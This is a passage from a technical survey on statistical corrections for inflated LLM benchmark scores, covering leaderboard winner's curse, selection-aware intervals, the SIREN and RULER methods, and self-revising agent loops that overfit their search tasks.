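Yang and Chen applied the method to the now-retired first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average score on six benchmarks. They tested 394 comparisons between a model and the next-ranked model from a different developer. Only 3 had a z-score above 1.645, the threshold with no correction for hidden variants. The median z-score was 0.17.

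This result mostly reflects how crowded the leaderboard was. Sorting 395 models by score puts similar scores next to each other, and few developers of mid-ranked models would advertise a lead over the next model down. The top three models had the three significant leads, and developers do advertise leads at the top of the list.

The top model led by about 1.05 points with a standard error of 0.40, so z was 2.61 and the uncorrected one-sided p-value is 0.0045. Bonferroni's correction multiplies this by the number of variants tested, so the lead remains significant at the 5% level with up to 11 variants. Yang and Chen's formula allows more if the variants are correlated.

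However, it requires the correlation with the competitor and the standard error of the lead, both estimated from the winner's own answers. The developer may have picked this variant partly because these estimates were favourable. Yang and Chen therefore replace them with cautious upper limits, which lowers the effective z-score from 2.61 to 2.46. The table gives the largest number of variants at which the claim stays significant.

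| Lowest correlation between siblings | Both estimates taken as exact | Cautious limit on the correlation with the competitor | Cautious limits on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 13 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 20 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 82 | 30 |

With 27 variants and both cautious limits, the claim is supported only if every pair of siblings has a correlation of at least 0.849. None of the twelve public families reached that. Treating MMLU's subjects as a sample also raises the required correlation, from 0.689 to 0.861, even with the estimates taken as exact.

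The lead is therefore credible if the developer tried five variants but doubtful if it tried twenty, and the public record doesn't show how many it tried. The figure of 27 comes from a different company and leaderboard.

The other two claims are less sensitive to the details. The third-placed model's lead (z = 1.81) is not significant after correction for as few as three variants. The second-placed model's lead (z = 3.26) is still significant after Bonferroni correction for 27. On the leaderboard's second version, a claim by the fourth-placed model (z = 3.01) remained significant under every correction with 27 variants and a sibling correlation of 0.56.

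### Correcting scores when every entry is visible

The winner's curse inflates the top score on a leaderboard even without hidden variants. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, November 2026) presents RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report), which corrects for this inflation using every entry's item-by-item results.

The ordinary bootstrap estimates the inflation in a winning model's score by repeatedly drawing $N$ items with replacement from a benchmark of $N$ items, ranking the models again, and recording how far each winner's new score exceeds its original one. The estimate is too low when the models are equally good, because the bootstrap treats chance gaps in their original scores as real.

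Two equally good models with independent errors illustrate the problem. Let $\sigma$ be the standard error of each score and $s = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ that of their difference. If the true gap were $d$, the winner's score would be too high by

$$s\,\varphi(d/s)$$

on average, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The true gap is zero, so the inflation is 0.56σ. The bootstrap instead uses the observed gap, which is typically about as large as $s$. Averaged over possible observed gaps, its estimate is 0.40σ, only 71% of the true inflation. Adding items does not help, because the observed gap and the noise shrink together.

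RULER uses the m-out-of-N bootstrap, which draws fewer items in each resample and so makes the noise larger than the accidental gaps in the original scores.

1. Draw $m$ of the $N$ items at random with replacement, keeping every model's result on each item. Xu and colleagues set $m$ to $N^{0.9}$, rounded down, which is 268 for 500 items.
2. Rank the models by their scores on these items.
3. For each position in the ranking, subtract the model's score on the full benchmark from its score in the resample.
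4. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences for each position.
5. Multiply by $\sqrt{m/N}$, since a smaller sample has more noise than the full benchmark, and subtract the result from the published score at that position.

In the example with two tied models, this recovers $1/\sqrt{1+m/N}$ of the inflation, or 81% for 500 items. The share approaches 100% only if $m/N$ approaches zero as the benchmark grows. Xu and colleagues prove that, in that case, the correction removes the main part of the bias at every position, provided that models are either exactly tied or clearly separated. In their simulation of two nearly tied models, the average inflation fell from 1.23 points to 0.22, which agrees with the calculation.

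A much smaller $m$ would correct ties better but would hide real differences. With a true gap of 10 points on 500 items, there is almost no inflation to remove, but RULER still subtracts 0.18 points at its usual setting and would subtract 0.82 if $m$ were $N^{0.6}$.

### Does the correction work?

Xu and colleagues tested RULER by randomly splitting each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times. They picked the top model on one half, corrected its score, and compared it with the same model's score on the other half. The average error was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the error fell from 1.96 to 0.18.

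The correction was less accurate on small benchmarks. On 50 instruction-following tasks from LiveBench, it left 3.2 of the original 7.8 points uncorrected. On 50 airline customer-service tasks, it subtracted 1.6 points too much.

Another test used 100 artificial benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, in which each model's true accuracy was known. RULER reduced the winner's average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21, while the ordinary bootstrap reduced it to 0.46. Individual corrected scores were still typically off by about 1.6 points, down from 2.0, because RULER corrects the systematic error but not the random error from having only 500 tasks.

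### SWE-bench Verified in February 2026

Xu and colleagues analysed a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified from 27 February 2026. It has 173 entries, each combining a language model with the agent code around it. Two entries built on Claude Opus 4.5 tied for first place at 79.2%, and RULER lowers both to 78.3%. This 0.9-point correction is an average over the two tied positions. The correction for first place alone is 1.1 points.

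The order at the top was also uncertain. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. For each entry, Xu and colleagues report the range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of resamples. This range is 1 to 6 for both leaders. They then group neighbouring entries whose ranges all share at least one rank.

The leading group has 13 entries. It grows to 24 if the ranges cover 95% of resamples, but shrinks to 4 if results on tasks from the same software project are correlated. The estimated inflation barely changes if they are correlated.

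During 2025 the record on this benchmark rose 13 times, and 7 of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model should be claimed as the best only if its lead exceeds the estimated inflation. The usual significance test is stricter. At 79% accuracy on 500 tasks, Wang's rule of thumb gives a paired standard error of about 1.8 points, so a new record would need a lead of about 3.6 points to be significant.

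The most direct remedy is a larger benchmark. Inflation falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so Xu and colleagues estimate that reducing it to half a point would take about 2,500 tasks.

### Confidence sets for ranks

RULER's ranges describe how ranks vary between resamples, but they do not guarantee that an entry's true rank lies inside the range with a stated probability. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) use tests between pairs of models to construct intervals with this guarantee.

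To find the possible ranks of one model among $J$, they test it against every other model in both directions. If $a$ models are significantly better and $b$ significantly worse, its rank lies between $1+a$ and $J-b$. Running this many tests would produce false positives, so they apply Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of $K$ p-values with $0.05/K$, the next with $0.05/(K-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

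The intervals' guarantee covers a model that someone named before seeing the scores. To cover whichever model ranks first, the intervals must hold for all models at once, which requires correcting for every pair on the leaderboard.

Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to 15 models that had answered 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects under 100 different prompts. When they treated all 570,000 answers per model as separate observations, every model's interval contained a single rank. When they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, the intervals widened and overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. The average scores were the same in both analyses. The intervals from the first analysis apply only to these questions and prompts, but most readers want to know how the models would rank on new subjects too.

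### Variants made in response to feedback

Neither Yang and Chen's curve nor RULER covers variants that a developer creates in response to benchmark results. Yang and Chen assume that all the siblings existed before anyone saw a score. RULER assumes a fixed list of entries. Xu and colleagues name adaptive submissions and selective reporting as further sources of bias.

Knowing the number of variants is not enough to correct for this kind of search, because the error also depends on how the scores are used. If someone picks the best of 27 lists of random answers, its score overstates its accuracy by 2.0 standard errors on average. If they instead use the 27 scores to combine the lists, as in the random-answer attack on a reused test set, the combined list's score overstates its accuracy by 3.3 standard errors on average.

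Private testing on Arena can supply feedback of this kind, including the prompts that visitors type. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of their variants from one to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also fine-tuned a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, was 49.9%, compared with 23.5% without Arena data. Performance on other tasks improved little.

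Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on Arena itself. The experiment still suggests that a developer can use the feedback both to choose a variant and to build one that scores better.

Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers how many candidates they tried and request a record showing that the developers fixed the list before receiving any scores. The number alone would not prove that they did. If a developer did use feedback from the scores, the operator can still score the final model on new items not used in the search.

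## Corrections for a recorded search, 2016 to 2026

A developer who has kept the score of every prompt in a search knows how many prompts were tried and can use one of several statistical methods to correct the winning score. Before choosing a method, the developer has to decide which quantity the corrected score should estimate.

### The winning prompt or the whole procedure

Suppose a developer scores two prompts on 500 items each and deploys the one with the higher score. Prompt A has a true accuracy of 76% and prompt B 72%. Each score has a standard error of 2.0 points, and the errors are independent. Prompt A scores higher in 92% of repetitions.

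One possible estimand is the true accuracy of the prompt that won, which is 76% or 72% depending on luck. Another is the average true accuracy of whatever this procedure deploys, which is 0.92 × 76% + 0.08 × 72%, or 75.7%. Write $D$ for the items used in the search, $\hat a(D)$ for the configuration that the search returns and $\mu(a)$ for the true accuracy of configuration $a$. The two estimands are then

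$$\theta_{\text{winner}} = \mu(\hat a(D)), \qquad \theta_{\text{procedure}} = \mathrm{E}\big[\mu(\hat a(D))\big],$$

where the average runs over new draws of the search items and over any randomness in the search.

Someone deploying the winning prompt needs to know its accuracy, while someone comparing two prompt optimisers or deciding whether tuning is worthwhile needs the average accuracy of winners across repeated searches. The winning score averages 76.1%, which is 0.4 points too high for both quantities. A score on fresh items estimates the accuracy of one winner, but its standard error leaves out the variation between winners, which here has a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Measuring that variation requires running the search again, because each search returns only one winner.

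### Intervals that cover every prompt at once

This example compares the corrections on ten prompts whose scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of 2.0 points. The winner scores 76%, and the uncorrected 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from 72.1% to 79.9%.

For ten prompts, Bonferroni's correction raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.81 and widens the interval to 70.4–81.6%. All ten such intervals contain their true values at once with at least 95% probability, so the winner's interval does too. A joint maximum test uses the multiplier $c$ that satisfies

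$$P(\max_i |Z_i| \le c) = 0.95,$$

where $Z_i$ is the error of prompt $i$ in standard errors. With independent errors, $c$ is 2.80 and almost nothing changes. If the errors correlate at 0.7, as they might when all the prompts answer the same items, $c$ falls to 2.61 and the interval to ±5.2 points. The developer must then estimate the correlations, whereas Bonferroni's correction holds for any correlation.

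This guarantee is an average over all the prompts that might have won. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated a contest in which one candidate was truly better than all the others by four standard errors. Nominal 90% Bonferroni intervals covered the winner's true value in 98.3% of all datasets, but in only 81.1% of those where the wrong candidate won, which made up roughly 9% of the total. Uncorrected intervals never covered the winner's true value when the wrong candidate won.

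Neufeld and colleagues prefer conditional coverage, meaning that the interval has its stated coverage for each candidate when that candidate wins. They argue that without it, a decision-maker who picks the wrong option is also likely to be misled about how good that option is. They accept that others may reasonably prefer the weaker guarantee, because it limits the share of misleading claims across many published winners and because conditional coverage can require very wide intervals.

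### Conditioning on the win

In 2016 Jason Lee, Dennis Sun, Yuekai Sun and Jonathan Taylor worked out exact conditional intervals for regression coefficients that an algorithm had selected from the same data. Their method also applies to the highest of several normally distributed scores. If the best rival scored $l$, the winner must have scored above $l$, so its score $y$ comes from a normal distribution with everything below $l$ cut off. With a true accuracy of $\mu$ and a standard error of $\sigma$, the chance of a winning score of at least $y$ is

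$$p(\mu) = \frac{1-\Phi\big((y-\mu)/\sigma\big)}{1-\Phi\big((l-\mu)/\sigma\big)} .$$

The 95% interval contains every $\mu$ for which $p(\mu)$ lies between 0.025 and 0.975.

If the best rival scored 72%, four points behind, the interval is 71.3–79.9%, much narrower than Bonferroni's. The interval widens to 39.0–78.9% if the rival scored 75.6%. A prompt with a true accuracy of 45% would almost never score above 75.6%, but if it did, it would probably score only slightly higher, as the winner did. The narrow win is therefore only weak evidence against even very low accuracies. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the average width of such intervals is infinite.

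The method also requires an exact description of the selection rule, and statisticians usually have to derive a new formula for each rule. This is feasible for a simple rule like "pick the highest score", but not when a developer looked at the scores, read some answers and settled on a prompt that seemed more robust, because there is no exact rule to condition on.

Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey published a compromise, the hybrid interval, in 2024. The method first builds intervals that cover all the candidates at once, using a small part of the error rate, for example 0.5 of the 5 percentage points. It then conditions on both the win and the winner's first interval containing its true score. The first step limits the final interval's width. In the close race, the hybrid interval is 69.1–79.0%. Its guarantee again holds on average, and like the conditional method, it needs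 approximately normal scores and a good estimate of their correlations.

### Ignoring rivals that never had a chance

Bonferroni's correction charges the same price for a hopeless prompt as for a close rival. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, introduced the zoom correction to avoid this. Let $\Delta_j$ be the gap between the winner's score and that of prompt $j$, and let $S(r)$ be the chance that a score is off by more than $r$ in either direction. The interval's lower end lies a distance $r$ below the winning score, where $r$ solves

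$$\sum_{j} S\!\left(\max\left\{r,\ \frac{\Delta_j - r}{3}\right\}\right) = 0.05 .$$

The upper end uses $\Delta_j + r$ instead of $\Delta_j - r$. A prompt that scores far below the best one adds almost nothing to the sum, which leaves nearly all of the 5% for prompts with competitive scores.

Suppose nine of the ten prompts scored 46% because they led the model to answer in a format the grader could not read. Each is 30 points behind the best prompt, so its term is the chance of an error of about 8.7 points, or 4.3 standard errors. The nine terms add up to about 0.01 of the 5 percentage points of allowed error probability, and the interval is 72.1–79.9%, the same as without correction.

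This happens only when the gaps are very large. The lower end stays at Bonferroni's value until some prompt trails by more than 22.5 points, which is four times the Bonferroni half-width. The upper end starts to move at a gap of 11.2 points. A search among sensible prompts rarely produces such gaps, and in the two closer races the zoom interval is identical to Bonferroni's.

The zoom correction is more useful on leaderboards, which mix strong and weak models. Zrnic and Fithian applied it to Chatbot Arena votes, without assuming anything about how the models' errors were related, and listed the models that could be the true best at the 90% confidence level. Compared with the full Bonferroni correction, it shortened the list from nine models to six for average win rate and from two to one for Bradley–Terry scores. Its guarantee is again an average over possible winners, but it requires only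 a valid bound on the error of each score.

### Keeping some items back

The simplest correction is a holdout, in which the developer chooses a prompt on 250 of the 500 items and scores it on the other 250. The halves are independent, so the ordinary interval around the second score has conditional coverage for the chosen prompt. Because that score uses only half the items, the interval widens to 5.5 points on either side.

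The holdout interval is almost exactly as wide as the Bonferroni interval for ten prompts. With a thousand prompts, the holdout interval stays the same, while the Bonferroni interval grows to ±8.1 points. But a holdout leaves fewer items for choosing a prompt, which makes the choice less reliable. If one of two prompts is truly two points better, a comparison on 500 items identifies it 76% of the time, and a comparison on 250 items identifies it 69% of the time.

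A developer can waste less data with data carving, which means choosing a prompt on the first half and then computing the interval from all 500 items, conditional on that choice. If the chosen prompt scores 76% on all 500 items and its best rival scored 75.6% on the first half, the carved interval is 69.5–79.2%, narrower than the holdout's. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes a similar gain for tests, including a case in which a conditional test rejects more often than a split-sample test with the same error rate.

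The same calculation applies if the developer adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2.0 points to every full score and picks the prompt with the highest noisy score. A little randomness in the choice removes the extremely wide intervals of the purely conditional method. Neufeld and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with regression trees, where randomised conditional intervals were narrower than those from sample splitting for a given quality of selection. Carving and randomised selection still require a formula for the particular selection rule, and ready-made software for carving is scarce.

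The table gives the interval for a winner that scores 76%. In the first two columns, every prompt is within 10 points of the winner. For carving, the rival's score is from the first half.

| Method | Best rival at 75.6% | Best rival at 72% | All rivals at 46% | Coverage guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 72.1–79.9% | 72.1–79.9% | 72.1–79.9% | None after selection |
| Bonferroni | 70.4–81.6% | 70.4–81.6% | 70.4–81.6% | On average |
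| Conditional | 39.0–78.9% | 71.3–79.9% | 72.1–79.9% | For each winner |
| Hybrid | 69.1–79.0% | 71.2–80.0% | 72.0–80.0% | On average |
| Zoom | 70.4–81.6% | 70.4–81.6% | 72.1–79.9% | On average |
| Holdout of 250 items | Holdout score ± 5.5 | Holdout score ± 5.5 | Holdout score ± 5.5 | For each winner |
| Carving | 69.5–79.2% | 71.4–79.9% | 72.1–79.9% | For each winner |

Every correction in the table except the holdout assumes, as used here, that the ten prompts existed before anyone saw a score. If scores shaped later prompts, a complete record of the search does not make these corrections valid. A conditional method could in principle account for that influence, but it would need an exact description of how each score led to the next prompt, which nobody can write for a person or a language model inventing prompts. A holdout needs no such description, but it fails if the developer returns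 to the search after seeing the holdout score, or if closely related items, such as questions about the same passage, end up on both sides of the split.

### SIREN

Modern prompt optimisers use scores to shape later prompts. In May 2026, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues proposed a method for this setting, SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split Evaluation), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. Ideally, they would estimate the average performance of tuning followed by deployment, but SIREN starts after the optimiser has finished and estimates a narrower quantity.

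1. Freeze a shortlist of $K$ configurations from the search.
2. Take a pool of $M$ items that the optimiser never used, and split it at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. Compute each configuration's average score $S_k$ on the scoring part, and turn the scores into weights $q_k$.
4. Compute each configuration's average score $T_k$ on the held-out part. The result for this split is the weighted average $\sum_k q_k T_k$.
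5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

The weights come from the softmax function,

$$q_k = \frac{e^{S_k/\tau}}{\sum_{\ell} e^{S_\ell/\tau}} .$$

Zhang and colleagues call the parameter $\tau$ a temperature, though it is unrelated to a model's decoding temperature. A very low value gives nearly all the weight to the top scorer, and a high value spreads it evenly. The result estimates the accuracy a developer would get by picking one configuration at random, with these weights as the probabilities.

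An item can affect the estimate in two ways. In a held-out part, it changes the scores being averaged. In a scoring part, it changes the weights. For each item $i$, SIREN adds up both effects over all the splits to get a contribution $\psi_i$, using the derivative of the softmax function for the effect on the weights. It then multiplies each item's contribution by an independent standard normal number $\zeta_i$ and computes

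$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \zeta_i\,(\psi_i - \bar\psi).$$

The confidence interval comes from the spread of the estimate over 2,000 repetitions, which shows how much the estimate would vary with a new pool of items. Every model and tuning budget uses the same $\zeta_i$ for a given item. This preserves the correlations from shared items, so the procedure can give intervals for many comparisons at once. The bootstrap never repeats the search or the splits, so in one test it ran about 38 times as fast as resampling the items and redoing all the splits, and it gave intervals of nearly the same width.

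Softmax matters because picking the top scorer makes the estimate jump when two configurations swap ranks. The derivative of that rule is zero almost everywhere, so the bootstrap does not capture the variance the jumps cause. Zhang and colleagues simulated two configurations on 500 items. When their true accuracies differed by roughly 4 to 5 points, 95% intervals based on picking the top scorer covered their target only 89.8% of the time. With softmax weights at $\tau = 0.1$, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% at every gap tested.

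### Eleven models on MMLU-Pro

The main experiment tested eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. Two optimisers, random search and DSPy, tuned each model's prompt on 100 items. DSPy is a software framework that writes and tests instructions and worked examples. Each optimiser ran with four budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens. Random search kept ten configurations, and DSPy kept six. The evaluation pools had 1,251 items for mathematics and 1,101 for law.

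For each subject and optimiser, eleven models and four budgets give 44 comparisons between a tuned model and the same model with its default prompt. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each reporting method gave the same winner as a common reference. The single holdout picks the top configuration on one part of the pool and scores it on the other, and the repeated holdout averages over ten such splits.

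| Subject and optimiser | Average excess of the maximum over the reference | Right verdicts of 44: maximum | Single holdout | Repeated holdout | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.1 points | 21 | 35 | 29 | 42 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.4 points | 33 | 31 | 39 | 43 |
| Law, random search | 1.9 points | 15 | 20 | 27 | 42 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.0 points | 40 | 35 | 40 | 40 |

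Reporting the highest score did badly with random search, where the tuned model was usually worse than the default according to the reference. With DSPy on law questions, the reference showed a gain in nearly every comparison, so reporting the highest score usually gave the right verdict even when it overstated the gain.

### What the reference rewards

The common reference for these figures is SIREN's own rule. Zhang and colleagues computed it by applying the same softmax weights to the same table of scores over 100,000 random splits instead of ten. SIREN's small errors therefore show that ten splits give nearly the same answer as 100,000, but not how well the estimate predicts performance on new items.

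The rule also differs from what most developers would do, which is to deploy the configuration with the highest score. The main experiment used $\tau = 1$ with scores between 0 and 1, so a configuration with a perfect score gets only 2.7 times the weight of one that fails every item. Two configurations scoring 30% and 25% get weights of 51% and 49%. SIREN's estimate is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist.

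Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, shows the difference on law questions with random search at the lowest budget. The default prompt scored 35.9%, the best tuned prompt 36.4%, and the reference was 31.7%. By that standard, tuning lost 4.2 points relative to the default, and reporting a small gain was wrong. But when Zhang and colleagues picked the top prompt on one part of the pool and scored it on the rest, it averaged 35.9% over ten splits. The top prompt was therefore much better than the typical one on the shortlist, and a developer who deploys it should fairly consider it tied with the default.

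The repeated holdout better shows how much luck inflates the maximum, because it also deploys the top scorer but scores it on other items. In the table's underlying figures, the maximum exceeds the repeated holdout by 0.7 to 0.9 points on average in all four groups. Even this gap slightly overstates the role of luck, since the holdout has fewer items for finding the best prompt. Most of the 3.1-point excess in mathematics with random search therefore comes from comparing the best prompt with an average one.

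Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and include a matched comparison, which measures each method against a target based on its own selection rule. Over all 176 comparisons, SIREN's advantage over the maximum disappears.

| Method | Average absolute error, common reference | Average absolute error, own target | Right verdicts of 176, own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1.85 points | 0.22 points | 165 |
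| Single holdout | 1.67 points | 1.28 points | 126 |
| Repeated holdout | 1.30 points | 0.56 points | 148 |
| SIREN | 0.24 points | 0.24 points | 165 |

This comparison is in turn biased in favor of the maximum, because it draws new samples from the observed items and treats each configuration's score on the full pool as its true accuracy. Any luck a configuration had on that pool therefore counts as skill. If ten prompts were equally good, with an accuracy of 25% on 1,251 items and errors correlated at 0.7, such luck would raise the best score by about 1.0 point on average, and the matched comparison would not account for it.

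Simulations with known true accuracies provide a fairer test. When all the configurations are equally good, picking the best and averaging the shortlist estimate the same true accuracy. With fifty such configurations and 500 items, the ordinary 95% interval around the maximum contained the true accuracy 49.3% of the time, compared with 94.4% for SIREN. Whenever the ordinary interval missed, it was too high. In a related simulation, two systems had the same true accuracy, but one developer tried fifty configurations and the other tried three. The system with fifty configurations had the higher maximum in 94% of repetitions.

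### After the search has finished

SIREN's guarantee is conditional on the finished search. Its interval accounts for variation in the pool of items, but not for the different shortlist that another run of the optimiser would have produced. Zhang and colleagues examined the difference by rerunning random search for Qwen3-8B on law questions, with five sets of development items and two random seeds for each. The configurations that the search returned averaged 35.2% on separate items, and SIREN's estimate from one of the runs was 35.0%. These results don't establish equivalence within the 1-point margin set in advance, because the true value of SIREN's rule in that run could plausibly differ from the average of the repeated searches by anything from −3.0 to +1.9 points.

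Nested cross-validation estimates the performance of the whole search procedure more directly. It divides the items into, for example, five parts, leaves out each part in turn, repeats the entire search on the rest, and scores the returned configuration on the part left out. In the same setting, using four seeds per part required 20 searches and gave an average score of 32.4%. The cost is modest for a small model and a simple search, but few developers could afford it for a long search with an expensive agent.

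A lower temperature would bring SIREN's rule closer to deploying the top configuration. At $\tau = 0.01$, scores of 30% and 25% get weights of 99% and 1%. But the estimate then starts to jump when configurations swap ranks, as it does when the top scorer gets all the weight.

A simpler report is enough for many developers. SIREN already requires a pool of items that the optimiser never used. If the optimiser returns a single configuration, the developer can score it on the whole pool and report an ordinary interval, which has conditional coverage however the search worked. For 25% accuracy on 1,251 mathematics items, that interval is ±2.4 percentage points.

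## Agents that revise themselves on a benchmark, 2025 to 2026

Scoring the final configuration on unused items works once a search has ended. But many developers now run searches with no natural end, in which a language model repeatedly edits an agent and whether each edit stays depends on a benchmark score. The simplest loop has five steps.

1. Score the current agent, called the incumbent, on a set of tasks.
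2. Show a language model the incumbent's code, scores and failures, and ask it for a change.
3. Score the changed agent on the same tasks.
4. If the score rose, make the changed agent the new incumbent.
5. Return to step 2.

The underlying model usually stays fixed. The edits affect its harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it.

Step 4 accepts many edits that don't improve the agent. Suppose such an edit changes the result on 8 of 40 tasks, with each result equally likely to get better or worse. The score rises 36% of the time.

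### Why the candidates cannot be listed in advance

As with any repeated use of a test set, earlier results shape later candidates, so Bonferroni's correction has to cover every candidate the loop could have tested. In ten rounds with one candidate each, the loop tests ten candidates, but each decision to keep or reject a change can lead to a different next candidate, so it could have tested any of $1 + 2 + \dots + 512 = 1{,}023$ candidates.

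Even that count applies only if the proposing model is told just whether each change was kept. If it is given the exact score on 500 tasks, each round has 501 possible outcomes. If it is told which tasks failed, each round has up to $2^{500}$. SIREN avoids the problem by starting only after the search has finished.

### Luck inside the loop

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, ran seven improvement methods 1,030 times in all to see whether benchmark scores can identify real improvements. They measured two sources of variation. Scoring the same finished agent again gives a different result, with variance $\sigma^2$. Running the same method again produces a different agent, whose true quality varies with variance $\tau^2$. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two methods with 80% probability at the 5% level, each method needs about

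$$N = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\tau^2+\sigma^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

complete runs.

Across 171 results from nine papers, the proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results included a variance estimate. Detecting a 3.4-point difference takes about 5 runs per method on SpreadsheetBench and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Comparing four methods on Terminal-Bench with one run each identifies the best one 33% of the time, versus 25% for a random guess.

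The same noise affects each decision within a run. Zeng and colleagues generated 100 candidate skills, which are written instructions for an agent, and checked how often common selection rules picked the better of two. A rule based on one attempt was right 49.7% of the time, and language models that read the full record of each attempt did no better. Even if two skills succeed on a task 60% and 50% of the time, one attempt with each puts the better skill ahead only 30% of the time and behind 20% of the time, so tossing a coin for the ties picks the better skill 55% of the time.

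Zeng and colleagues took 16 runs of two methods on Terminal-Bench and scored every intermediate agent eight more times on the same tasks. The gains recorded during the runs were 6.9 to 9.0 points, but on re-evaluation the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. Because the tasks were the same, the recorded gains came from lucky attempts rather than a lucky choice of tasks.

The candidates included some real improvements, but they were small. In a separate test on ten tasks, the best of 100 skills succeeded in 57.5% of 160 attempts, compared with an average of 49.2%. A success rate over 160 attempts can have a standard error of up to 4.0 points, so the best of 100 equally good skills could beat the average by as much as 9.9 points through luck. A more careful analysis picked the best skill for each task and subtracted the gain that equally good skills would have shown by luck. The remaining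 gain was about 3.4 points.

### Search tasks and new tasks

Finding out whether an agent has adapted to particular tasks requires testing it on new ones, because repeating the attempts does not reveal this. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) gave three methods 200 attempts each to improve an agent on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks, then added 10 new tasks. They ran each task twice. The published pass rates imply these numbers of successes.

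| Agent | Search tasks (24 attempts) | New tasks (20 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15 | 10 |
| GEPA, which edits prompts | 17 | 7 |
| Meta Harness, which edits harness code | 16 | 14 |
| RELAI-VCL, which rejects edits that break solved tasks | 19 | 13 |

GEPA's agent did better than the unchanged agent on the search tasks and worse on the new ones. Three successes out of 20 are weak evidence, but the prompt supports the same conclusion. It grew from 5 lines to 103, with the added text organised as lessons for individual tasks. After a second round of 200 attempts on all 22 tasks, RELAI-VCL rose from 32 to 34 successes out of 44, while Meta Harness fell from 30 to 26. The researchers, who work at RELAI, conclude that only their method keeps improving, but differences of two to four attempts are too small to establish that.

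*Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared two loops on five benchmarks. In one loop, the proposing model also kept a written record of what it had learned about the tasks. Both loops scored lower on held-out tasks than on search tasks on every benchmark. The loop with the record kept its lead on all five held-out sets, by margins from 2.2 points on 66 Terminal-Bench tasks to 15.2 points on 99 questions from GAIA, a test of research with tools. By the rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the GAIA margin is about three standard errors, while the Terminal-Bench margin is well within the noise.

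Success on held-out tasks did not guarantee success with another model. When the researchers replaced the underlying model, the loop with the record still led on GAIA. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday phone apps, its agent ran out of context and returned nothing on 65 to 99 of 372 tasks. At the highest reasoning setting, it scored 51.6%, while the other loop's agent scored 68.5%. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report similarly uneven transfer in *MemoHarness*. Their harness raised average success by 9.8 points across six other models but improved results on only some of the unfamiliar benchmarks.

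A better score can also come from making more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Terminal-Bench, giving each the same budget and no access to the tasks' automatic tests. Averaged over three models, the original harness solved 68.2% of tasks. Revising it for five rounds gave 67.4%, while making five attempts and letting the model choose one gave 72.3%. Revision worked better in long games with detailed feedback, beating repeated attempts by 80% on ARC-AGI-3. But the loop adapted the harness to the same game it was scored on, so the gain doesn't show that the revisions would help on other games.

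### When gains carried over

The strongest case for transfer is *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, a study from the company Weco AI (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026). In its system, AIDE², one agent rewrites the code of a second agent, which then tries to improve programs in machine learning, algorithm design and agent design. The second agent sees a public score for each program. The system keeps a rewrite only if the resulting programs do better on hidden data than those of every earlier version, under the same spending limit.

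Over eight days AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the hidden grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The winner's curse applies to the 0.778 because the hidden grade was also used to choose the winner. The final agent was also tested on four outside benchmarks, where the winner's curse does not apply because they played no part in the run. It beat the original agent on all four and matched or exceeded an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

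One of the four benchmarks behind those results was a single weather-forecasting task with three runs per agent. The agent accepted at step 47 outperformed the final one on two of the four, so the later rewrites did not improve performance on every benchmark. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one noisy comparison can lead the loop to accept a worse agent and build on it.

The gains that carried over came mostly from general changes. AIDE²'s final agent switches between search strategies when progress stalls and keeps its prompts short. The Meta Harness change that helped on new tasks made the agent better at detecting when a command had finished. GEPA instead added advice about the tasks it had already seen. AIDE² also ran each candidate several times on varied tasks, so candidates benefited less from luck and memorised details. Chen, Tian and colleagues reduced noise by removing unstable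 tasks from two of their search sets. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

### How often studies check

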